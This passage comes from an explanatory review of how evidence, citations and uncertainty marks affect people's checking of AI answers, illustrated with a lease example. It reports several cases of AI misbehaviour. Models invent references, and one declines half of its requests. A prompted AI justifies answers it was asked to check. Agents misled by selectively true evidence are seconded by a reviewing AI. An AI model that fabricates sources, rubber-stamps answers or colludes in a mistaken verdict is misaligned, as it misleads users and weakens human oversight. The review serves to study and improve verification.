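- Coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources. If 45 of 50 claims have one, coverage is 0.9.
- Soundness is the share of citations whose source entails the claim strongly enough to pass a chosen threshold. If 48 of 60 citations pass, it is 0.8.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts among the retrieved sources that the system reports. If it reports one of four, the score is 0.25.
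- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim using the record and its sources.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with a constructed example, not a test of a working system, in which two systems answer the same question from the same four sources. The system without explicit reasoning steps scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency, while the system with explicit steps scores 1 on all three. They expect the records to save money overall, because automated checks take milliseconds per claim and manual checking can cost more than generating the report.

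A system with a perfect score for contradiction transparency could still make the lease error, because the score counts only conflicts among sources that the system retrieved. If the system never retrieves the schedule, it has no conflict to report, and the record for "six months" looks complete. The list of searches that Jing asks for would help, because a reviewer could see that the system never looked at the back of the lease.

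The links in these records also provide supporting evidence, even though the reasoning steps read like an account of how the model reached its conclusion. A language model writes those steps, and it can write a sound deduction of "six months" from clause 14 even if it first reached that answer another way. A separate causal field would make the difference visible. The link from clause 14 could then give the manager its entailment score of 0.97 and the developer its deletion weight of 4.

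## Which evidence should be shown, and in what order?

Suppose a search finds twenty sentences that bear on the notice period in a lease. One sentence may not be enough for the property manager to tell whether the system's answer is right, but if she sees all twenty, she may give up before she reaches the one that matters. Most systems show a small set and hide the rest, which researchers call evidence selection. Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, point out that selecting too few sentences can omit a crucial one, while selecting too many can bury it. They propose evidence ranking instead, which keeps every candidate sentence and orders them so that the reader has enough evidence to decide as early as possible and can then stop reading.

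### Ranking evidence so that the reader can stop

One of their examples is the claim that the album "Telos" was by a band that formed in New York City. The first sentence in the ranked list says that "Telos" is an album by the band Forevermore, and the third says that Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. These two sentences refute the claim only together. The fifth sentence repeats what the first says, so the third and fifth would also be enough.

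The minimal sufficient rank (MSR) is the position in the list at which the reader has first seen enough to verify or refute the claim. In this example it is 3. The ideal minimal sufficient rank (IMSR) is the lowest MSR that any ordering of the same sentences could achieve, which is 2 here because the claim takes two sentences to refute. The score for the claim is

1 / (MSR − IMSR + 1) = 1 / (3 − 2 + 1) = 0.5.

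A perfect ordering scores 1 regardless of how many sentences the claim needs, because subtracting the IMSR excludes the sentences that must be read in any order. For a single claim, the number of unnecessary sentences is 1 divided by the score, minus 1, so a score of 0.5 means one unnecessary sentence (1/0.5 − 1 = 1).

An average score over many claims does not convert back this way. Suppose one ranking is perfect and another makes the reader go through nine needless sentences. The scores are 1 and 0.1. Converting their average, 0.55, gives less than one needless sentence per claim, but the real average is 4.5. A good average can therefore hide a few very long searches. Alt and colleagues found that every method they tried sometimes made the reader go through ten or more sentences, although three or fewer could settle most claims.

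A model can rank the evidence sentences in two ways. One-shot ranking orders them all in a single pass. It may put two sentences about who recorded "Telos" at the top because both are closely related to the claim, even though the second adds nothing. Incremental ranking chooses the best sentence first, then repeatedly picks the one that adds most to those already chosen. Once the list contains a sentence naming the band, the sentence about Indianapolis moves ahead of the repeat. However, incremental ranking requires running the model once for each position in the list.

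On 1,000 claims from three fact-checking collections, incremental ranking with GPT-4o raised the average score from 0.69 to 0.75. It placed a smallest sufficient set at the top for 62.9% of claims, up from 56.2%. Ranking by embedding similarity in one pass scored 0.47. The incremental method still had trouble combining evidence, scoring 0.94 on claims that one sentence could settle but 0.51 on claims that needed three or more.

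Alt and colleagues then tested ranking on five computer science students, using 100 claims. Each student judged 40 claims, half with ranked evidence and half with a fixed selection. With ranking, they saw the top sentence first and could click to reveal the next, while the fixed selection appeared all at once and they could not ask for more.

| Result | Ranking | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | 94% | 74% |
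| Wrong decision | 1% | 3% |
| "Can't decide" | 5% | 23% |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |
| Read more than necessary | 10% | 35% |

The claims needed 1.88 sentences on average, and students using the ranking read only slightly more than that. Students who could not decide accounted for 18 points of the 20-point gap in correct decisions, probably because the fixed sets often lacked a sentence they needed. The ranking group saw the evidence in a better order and could also see more of it, and the study does not separate the two effects. A "show more" button on the fixed selection might have closed much of the gap. Five students from the researchers' own institution are also too few to predict how other reviewers would behave.

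The claims were easier than the lease in one respect. Alt and colleagues left out claims without enough evidence to decide, and they found no contradictions in the samples of evidence sets they inspected. In the lease, clause 14 seems sufficient to confirm "six months", but the schedule changes the period to nine months. A ranking that puts clause 14 first would score 1, and the manager would stop before reaching the schedule.

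### Evidence against the answer

Contrary evidence gives a reviewer a specific reason why the answer might be wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested one way of providing it. In the study, 80 people judged claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants read one ChatGPT explanation of why the claim was true or false, and its verdict was correct 78% of the time. Others read two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. Another group read ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

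| What people saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Ten retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |

Arguing both sides raised accuracy by 21 points when the single explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when it was right. If e is the model's error rate, the two-sided display improves overall accuracy only when

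21e > 14(1 − e),

which means that the model must be wrong more than 40% of the time. This assumes that people would respond in the same way at other error rates. With a model that errs 5% of the time, arguing both sides would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer cost about 13 times as much as rejecting a right one. That could be true of a cancer diagnosis but is unlikely for a trivia question.

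The two-sided display did no better than the retrieved passages, partly because a language model can write a convincing case for a false claim. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The supporting explanation repeated this, while the opposing one correctly ranked him fifth. People who had only the explanations often chose the more persuasive one. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers also showed raters two opposing AI cases about whether a sentence was accurate. The raters did about as well as without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, and the researchers suspect that the raters ignored both cases.

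Naming a second possible answer has a similar weakness. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, "Top-2" assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered wrongly, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

These results favor showing contrary passages over contrary arguments. The manager can check the notice period herself by reading the schedule, whereas a paragraph arguing that the period might be longer gives her another opinion to weigh. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which participants often used evidence this way, to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

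### The model's uncertainty about particular parts

A system can also mark the words or steps where the model's uncertainty is highest. Many systems measure this by the probability the model assigned to each word when generating it. A low probability means the model could easily have generated something else, which is a reason to look more closely but doesn't mean the word is wrong.

The most encouraging result comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), in which 120 people compared pairs of cars using a search tool built on GPT-3. For some, the tool highlighted figures in red when the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. On a task where the tool often reported the wrong cargo space, 26% of people without highlights chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who also saw high-confidence figures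 in green. The gain came largely from people asking the tool again after seeing a red figure. The researchers had chosen an error that the model made with low confidence, and had supplied the tool with the correct figures for later questions. The experiment therefore shows that people will act on a highlight when it marks a real error and they can get a reliable answer by asking one more question.

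Code that a model assigns a low probability is often correct. A new function could have many suitable names, for example, so any one name has a low probability. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the highlight falls on a function's name while the error is a 1 that should be −1. In the paper's study of 30 programmers, highlighting low-probability code gave no benefit. Tasks took an average of 9.58 minutes with these highlights and 9.28 minutes without any. When the highlights marked code that programmers were likely to change, the average fell to 8.61 minutes. That was clearly faster than with the low-probability highlights, but the advantage over no highlights was less certain. The predictions of likely changes came from watching other programmers fix the same code, so a general tool would probably do less well.

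Marks can also make people less careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. Neither reliably improved accuracy. One possible reason, suggested in *SpanUQ* (2026), is that readers may assume that unhighlighted text has been checked. This assumption is most dangerous when a model repeats the same false claim every time, because measures based on consistency then show low uncertainty. For example, a model that always overlooks the schedule would give "six months" with no mark.

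In Bo, Wan and Anderson's *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Uncertainty highlighting changed their reliance on the model less than a warning did, and less than advice that withheld the direct answer. It also worsened their opinion of the advice.

Professional translators did benefit from highlights, although most did not think so. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed meanings and altered numbers, in machine translations that 24 translators then edited. Translators with highlights edited 16–20% more of these errors than those without, but were not consistently faster. Most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and they gave little praise even to highlights based on other professionals' corrections. A company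 that relied on surveys of its reviewers might therefore remove flags that help them.

Too many marks are also a problem. Early users of the programming tool *HiLDe* (2025) found heavy highlighting overwhelming. Marks, like evidence, can be ranked. Mei, Liu and Zhuang's *U-Lens* (2026) ranks uncertain passages for inspection and gives context and possible responses for each. In a study of 18 people, it made verification more efficient than plain confidence marks did. The code reviewer in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) ranks possible problems by severity and shows only the top few, giving correctness and security priority over style.

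Evidence should be ranked by how much harm an error would do as well as how likely the error is. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model misspelled the tenant's middle name, which would cost $10, and a 5% chance that it got the notice period wrong, which would cost $1,000. The expected losses are $3 and $50, so the manager should check the notice period first, even though sorting by uncertainty would put the name first. The US Food and Drug Administration likewise advises software makers to put the information most relevant to a decision first.

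### Missing inputs, source quality and empty searches

Sometimes the most useful flag is for missing information. Clause 14 may refer to a schedule that is not in the uploaded file, or one page may be too blurred to read. If the model flags the gap, the manager knows what to ask for and that "six months" is correct only if the missing material doesn't change it. The model can also flag an unusual input, such as a lease in an unfamiliar format, so that she knows the model's usual accuracy may not apply.

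The effect of such a flag may depend on whether the person then gets the missing material. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023), people judged a question-answering system's answers with or without background information. The background helped them decide when to rely on the system, but left them overconfident in their own wrong judgments. Highlighting the important parts didn't help them notice wrong answers. For the lease, this suggests attaching the missing schedule where possible, because a notice alone doesn't let the manager read it.

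A reviewer can use source quality to judge how much weight a passage deserves. A signed lease, an unsigned draft and an agent's email could all contain the words "six months' written notice", and a test of whether the words support the answer would score all three the same. A label with the document's type, date and version would let the manager tell them apart. Jing similarly asks that systems used in humanities research make clear whether a judgment comes from an original text, a translation, a later study, the web or the model's own background knowledge. The DeepMind researchers warned their raters that a quotation would match its web page exactly but the page might still be untrustworthy.

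A notice that the system found no evidence also needs to state what the system searched. Jing's suggested wording limits the finding to "the current knowledge base and retrieval scope", because the evidence may be outside that scope or the search may have missed it. In the study by Si and colleagues, the ten retrieved passages contained all the sentences needed to check the claim in 81.5% of cases, and none of them in 7%, although Wikipedia contained them. A useful notice for the manager might therefore read: "No clause on early departure found in pages 1–70. Pages 71–90 not searched."

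### When true passages mislead

Selective disclosure means showing true passages while leaving out others that would change the conclusion. A salesperson may do this on purpose, but it may also happen by accident in a search system. Checking the quotations won't reveal the omission, because they are all genuine, like the sentence from clause 14. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that true fragments could also lead AI agents to unsupported conclusions, and that a second AI reviewing the same evidence often agreed.

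Accidental omissions seem to harm people's judgments too. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people were less accurate when the retrieved passages lacked some of the necessary evidence. People who saw only the claims showed no such drop, which suggests that the missing evidence, not the difficulty of the claims, caused it.

Every summary leaves something out, so flagging every omission would be useless. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight kinds of omission in news, including missing background, comparisons, consequences and viewpoints. One kind, the simplification of complex issues, was more common in real news than in misinformation. A model should flag an omission when restoring the material could change the decision, so it should flag the omission of the schedule but not that of the parking clause.

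One remedy is to always rank the strongest contrary passage second. If an answer needs two supporting sentences, this moves the MSR from 2 to 3 and lowers the score to 0.5. The reader has to read one extra sentence, as in the "Telos" example, and in the lease that sentence would reveal the error. This remedy works only if the system has found a contrary passage.

A second system could search for one if it had the whole lease and an instruction to find anything that would make "six months" wrong. Asking it only whether clause 14 supports the answer would repeat the first system's mistake. The wording of the instruction also matters. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints a prompt that developers gave an AI judge for checking clinical notes against transcripts. They instructed the judge not to flag information that was in the transcript but missing from the note. If it follows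 that instruction, it will not report a missing allergy, even if it notices the gap. The researchers also tested a version that instructed the judge to flag important omissions, such as a diagnosis or a medication.

Another remedy is to check whether the evidence establishes the conclusion directly or only with an added assumption. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that makes this check and reports the result to the AI agent, which improved the accuracy of the agents' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. This would help with conclusions that go beyond the passages shown, but it might not help with the lease, because clause 14 directly supports "six months".

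A search for counterevidence that finds nothing is still informative, provided that it would probably have found something. Suppose 5% of leases contain a clause that overrides the one the model cites, and the second system finds such a clause 80% of the time. If it never raises a false alarm, the chance that an overriding clause exists after an empty search is

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%.

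If the second system uses the same model and search index as the first, it may miss many of the same clauses. If it detects only 20% of the clauses the first system missed, an empty search would lower the chance of an overriding clause only from 5% to about 4%. The manager would see the same "nothing found" message whether the detection rate was high or low. To measure that rate, someone would have to run the second system on leases with known overriding clauses that the first system missed, and count how many it finds.

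## Do people catch more errors when they are shown evidence?

People tend to catch more errors when they can compare an answer with its source. A model's explanation of its own answer can instead make them accept more errors. Overall accuracy can hide this difference, because a reviewer who accepts everything from an accurate model also scores well. The rates at which people accept correct answers and wrong answers are more informative. The gap between them is 100 percentage points for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who accepts everything.

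### Passages compared with explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, asked 162 people in the United States to check facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, participants judged five answers, such as where the study took place and what threatened the animal. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

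| Result | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer judged correctly | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows follow from the published figures. If people accept a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones, then

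answers accepted = 0.7a + 0.3b

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b).

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves 0.3 − 0.6b. In the explanation group this difference is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so b is about 0.6.

People accepted correct answers about 65 percentage points more often than wrong ones, whether they were shown the full article or the passages. With the explanation, the gap was below 40 points. The passages let people tell right from wrong as well as the full article did, and in less time, but also made them more inclined to reject answers. People took about eight seconds longer per answer with the passages than with the explanation, and caught roughly twice the share of errors.

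None of this is visible in overall accuracy, where the differences were small enough to be due to chance. If the model were better, with only 5% of its answers wrong, and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would be the most accurate, at about 95%, compared with 90% for the full article and 84% for the passages. But it would still accept 60% of the errors. The passage group would lose accuracy by rejecting many correct answers, which matters little if a rejection only leads to a second look.

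Two features of the design limit how far these results apply. Participants were told that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. But that AI was prompted to justify the answer, and it often did, though it sometimes objected. An AI instructed to look for mistakes might have done less harm.

Irons and colleagues also planted the errors. The model's original answers were all correct, so they asked it for plausible false ones, such as that a study done in Scotland took place in Alberta. One sentence of the article exposes that error. When a model overlooks an exception, as with the schedule at the back of the lease, the best-matching passages may all seem to support its answer. People shown those passages would probably catch fewer errors of that kind.

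### Highlights and claim-by-claim checks

*PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that highlights the part of a web page that an answer came from. For tasks that span several pages, the extension also saves evidence from each step, including marked-up screenshots. In the paper's experiment, 92 students each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with up to three minutes for each. Some answers were about facts on long, crowded pages such as transit timetables. Others came from tasks with several steps, such as finding a photo of a film character and adding her clothes to a shopping cart.

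Highlights helped the students judge both correct and wrong answers. With highlights, they accepted 86% of the correct answers, up from 71%, but still accepted 30% of the wrong ones, down from 40%. The gap between the two rates therefore widened from 31 points to 56, which is a better result than if they had simply accepted more answers of both kinds.

The highlights saved time only on correct answers, where the average fell from 82 seconds to 71. Wrong answers took about 76 seconds with or without highlights. This resembles the maze, where a drawn path can confirm the model's answer but can't refute it. A student who sees that the highlighted text doesn't match the answer may still search the rest of the page for support.

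On the long pages, students were right 53% of the time without highlights, barely better than guessing, and 62% of the time with them. In the tasks with several steps, accuracy rose from 76% to 88%. Part of the gain probably came from showing the evidence at all. Without it, 15% of participants said they couldn't confirm what the AI had done. One assumed the third item in a shopping cart was the right one, "even though I can't see that for certain".

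More detailed evidence doesn't always change what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interface that splits an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims in the source papers. It marks claims that the papers don't support and relevant claims that the answer left out. In the test, 26 NASA researchers edited two AI-written drafts about papers on Mars exploration, using this interface for one and ordinary clickable citations for the other.

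The researchers trusted the AI less after using the detailed interface, rating it 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22. But they didn't edit the drafts more. The edited drafts scored 0.75 for similarity to the originals with the detailed interface and 0.73 with ordinary citations, where 1 means no edits. People who trusted the AI less tended to edit more when they had ordinary citations, but not when they had the detailed interface.

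Martin-Boyle and colleagues treat unchanged text as reliance on the AI, but a careful researcher might check a sentence, find it correct and leave it alone. One participant made no edits but questioned the chatbot to test the draft's accuracy. Because their score counts changed words rather than corrected errors, it can't distinguish sensible reliance from over-reliance. The experiment suggests that making people more suspicious is not enough to make them revise a text.

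### Fact-checking with the evidence on the same screen

In Irons's experiment, people who read an explanation couldn't see the article. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave everyone access to evidence and varied the explanation. Each of the 208 participants considered eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty score, and its verdict was wrong half the time. Participants could open two evidence documents beside the verdict. They then chose to use the verdict or to "do more research".

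One group also read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, and the third read only a restatement of the verdict and the score.

| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the AI's uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

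The groups differed so little in how often they used the AI's verdicts that the differences could be due to chance. In every group, people used correct verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so the explanations made people neither better nor worse at telling them apart. The explanations did make people open fewer documents. Because they quoted and summarized the documents, they may have replaced some of the reading without misleading people. Some participants compared the explanations with the evidence and spotted errors in the AI's reasoning when the two didn't match.

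Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have access to the evidence. This would explain why their results differ from Irons's, but every group in their experiment had evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence reduced over-reliance. Choosing "do more research" also doesn't mean that a participant caught an error, since participants chose it for more than a quarter of the correct verdicts. They still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

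The researchers left source names off the evidence documents so that familiar names wouldn't influence participants. Several participants looked for other signs of quality and treated statistics as a reason to believe a document. The same habit could lead people to believe a false claim because it contains a precise percentage.

### Clinicians and biased advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from an AI that has learned a misleading pattern. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions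 they saw came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that influenced the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. With the biased models, the difference of about 2 points between having heat maps and not having them could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval was from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). The heat maps may have helped a little, but they probably didn't undo most of the harm.

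The heat maps did contain a useful warning. Malcom and Smith's university news report, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describes a model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Fok and Weld expected highlights to help when they expose an obvious flaw like this, but the experiment suggests that clinicians may not act on such a flaw even when the heat map shows it. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand what the explanation means.

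Written explanations may have the same limitation. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) tested how language models' lists of possible diagnoses affected physicians diagnosing rare blood diseases. The lists helped less experienced physicians, but biased responses greatly reduced the benefit, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that research has mostly measured whether the models' diagnoses are correct and has neglected how their explanations influence physicians.

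The effect of location marks also depends on whether the software's advice is right. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes drawn by detection software. When the software was right, the boxes raised every reader's accuracy, by 14 to 22 percentage points. When it missed an abnormality, one reader's accuracy was 67% without the display and 17% with it, but the other two did somewhat better with it. The percentages are consistent with only 12 missed cases, so the result illustrates how much readers can differ but is not an estimate of the average effect.

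### What people do outside experiments

In everyday use, unlike in an experiment, nobody instructs people to judge the answers, and people often have little to check them against. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations, using a language model to classify what the user did after each answer. In 368,644 exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. The user questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these and carried on without visible doubt in the rest.

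This figure counts a user who only asks "Are you sure?" as checking, so it doesn't measure independent verification. It may also miss users who carried on after checking the answer elsewhere, because the records don't include clicks on sources or searches in another window. Biswas and Lin didn't assess whether the answers were correct, so the records can't show whether the answers people doubted were wrong.

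The study did measure how often an answer gave the user something to inspect. Of the answers with checkable content, 31.9% appealed to an outside authority, using words such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The method for detecting appeals to authority also picked up irrelevant phrases, but after a correction for this, the appeals were still about 16 times as common as web addresses. The saved records may have lost links from some answers, especially on the search service Perplexity.

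Doubt was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than help with writing. Users can often test technical advice quickly, for example by trying a command to see whether it works. We therefore can't infer much from the 28.7% average about how carefully a particular person checks a particular kind of answer.

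People are probably also more likely to check evidence when it takes less effort to reach. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people followed links to sources only 10–28% of the time. In their own study, with the documents on the same screen, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Taking part in a fact-checking experiment may also have made them more diligent than usual.

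### When research increases confidence in a wrong answer

Reviewers who open a source can still miss errors if they read it with the answer already in mind. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that agrees with an existing belief and to give it too much weight. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how people evaluate answers on subjects they don't know well. They hired 106 UK freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

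Participants first gave the probability that each choice was correct. They then saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and revised their estimates again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

After their research, participants were right on 73–74% of the questions, no better than if they had accepted every answer. Their confidence in the model's answer rose further during the research, though less when the answer was wrong. Many took the absence of a contradiction as support. One participant who had become more confident in a wrong answer found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

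Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds agreement, so the rise on wrong answers needs a closer look. Suppose a search finds agreement for 90% of correct answers and for 70% of wrong ones. Agreement should then multiply the odds that the answer is correct by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. A failure to find it should multiply them by 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. For wrong answers, the average change in log-odds is

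0.7 × ln(0.9 / 0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.1 / 0.3) ≈ −0.15.

Confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall on average, even though most of these searches find agreement. The same holds for any informative search, provided that the person knows how often each result occurs. The participants' average confidence rose, which suggests that they gave agreement too much weight or missed signs of error. However, only 12 of the 48 answers were wrong, and they were all on questions that GPT-4 had failed to answer correctly. Online material about those questions may have been unusually misleading.

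Half of the participants also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them test its answer. The questions didn't improve their accuracy, and in the first wave of the experiment they made it slightly worse. Experts reviewed the questions for the 12 wrong answers and judged that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert toward the correct answer. These participants used outside sources, but the model that made the error still influenced where they looked.

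Recchia and colleagues also suggest that chatting may not explain the success of a 2022 experiment, in which people who could chat with a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. The reanalysis found that, on the factual questions, people did best when they didn't chat with the model at all, and that longer conversations went with lower accuracy. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others. The longer conversations may not have caused the lower accuracy, because harder questions probably also led to longer conversations.

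This strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the model is right 80% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%, which is better than the model alone, although the person has not evaluated any of its arguments. The advantage disappears once the model can answer everything the person knows. The remaining errors are all on questions where the person simply accepts the model's answer.

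### Why the results differ

The type of evidence accounts for much of the difference between these experiments. People can use a passage to form their own judgment, whereas an explanation that argues for an answer also gives them the conclusion. Irons and colleagues connect their results to older research on automation, which found that people usually do better when a machine gathers information for them, but become worse at noticing errors when it also makes the decision.

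People use evidence they already have in mind more easily than evidence they have to open. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study in which 21 people reviewed AI recommendations for everyday decisions such as shopping and travel. Six noticed a recommendation that broke a requirement in their instructions, but only one noticed a factual error that contradicted a source.

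In the main experiment, the AI asked half of the 180 participants two questions about their preferences before it answered. These participants felt better understood, spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to miss an error in the part of the answer that the questions had been about. The questions contained no evidence that the answer was correct, but participants behaved as though it needed less checking. Most of all 180 participants had reported that they always or often check details themselves when they use AI.

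Longer answers are harder to check with short evidence. When Irons and colleagues analyzed simple answers separately, such as the location of a study, accuracy was similar in all three groups. With lists and summaries, people who had the full article were more accurate than those who had an explanation, and the explanations increased acceptance most. People who had the passages also seemed less accurate than those who had the full article, but that difference could have been due to chance. Three paragraphs can easily contain a location, but they may not mention every threat to an animal. The property manager could check a notice period against one or two clauses, but she would need most of the lease to check a summary of the tenant's duties.

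Time pressure can stop people from acting on their doubts. More than half of the NASA researchers mentioned the limit of about 20 minutes per draft, and some also complained that the chatbot was slow and the screen cluttered. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". By contrast, Warren and colleagues found that people concentrated on the evidence and largely ignored the AI in early trials of their fact-checking task, which had no time limit and asked whether each claim was true. They then added a five-minute limit and asked people whether to use the AI's verdict, which drew attention back to the AI. Because they made both changes together, the trials don't show which one mattered more.

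Extra time helps only if people know how to use it, as the freelancers' 20 minutes of research showed. Putting the evidence in a better order can reduce the time they need. In the small ranking study by Alt and colleagues, for example, students stopped after two or three sentences.

Expertise gives people only limited protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives more detail on the mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers. The 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which established the system's credibility. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced readers were right only 24.8% of the time, not much better than inexperienced readers. The suggestions were simulated, so a real product's errors might be easier or harder to recognize.

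Less experienced people also have more to gain when the advice is right. In the study of rare blood diseases, the AI's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations improved performance among 4,302 online participants who sorted radiology reports into normal and abnormal. An overall improvement like this can come entirely from people accepting more of the AI's correct answers. A hospital that tests such a tool on junior staff would therefore need to include cases where the AI is wrong and report the results on those cases separately.

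## How often is the flagged evidence wrong or misleading?

In audits from 2026, the share of checked citations with faults ranged from almost none to more than half, depending on the system and on what counted as a fault. A citation can fail in four ways, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

| Failure | Example from a lease | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The model cites clause 41, but the lease has only 30 clauses | Looking for the clause |
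| The source exists but does not support the claim | Clause 14 covers notice from the landlord, not the tenant | Reading the clause |
| The source supports the claim, but the model did not use it | The model answers "six months" because that period is common, then attaches clause 14 | Deleting the clause and running the model again |
| The source is genuine but outdated or about something else | Clause 14 comes from a draft that the signed lease replaced | Checking the date and looking for a newer version |

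### Sources that do not exist

A model without a search tool has to write references from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published papers and asked the models to supply it. They then searched for every title in four bibliographic indexes. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper. Among the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%.

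Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, invented 98.4% of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Among the answers it did give, the rate was 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13.0% of its references.

Models can also give a real title with false details. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier 75.8% of the time, but got every detail right only 48.1% of the time. Models typically gave the correct first author and made up the rest. The test was probably harsher than ordinary use, because the prompt required a complete reference. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was itself made up, so there may have been no real paper that fit.

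In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 slightly older models to list computer science papers. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for one from Tencent, and turning on web search made no consistent difference. A recent date was a useful warning sign, since 99% of the references dated 2025 were invented, compared with about 28% of those dated 2000. When the models were given 100 references to check, half of them invalid, they judged 38% correctly on average, which is worse than guessing.

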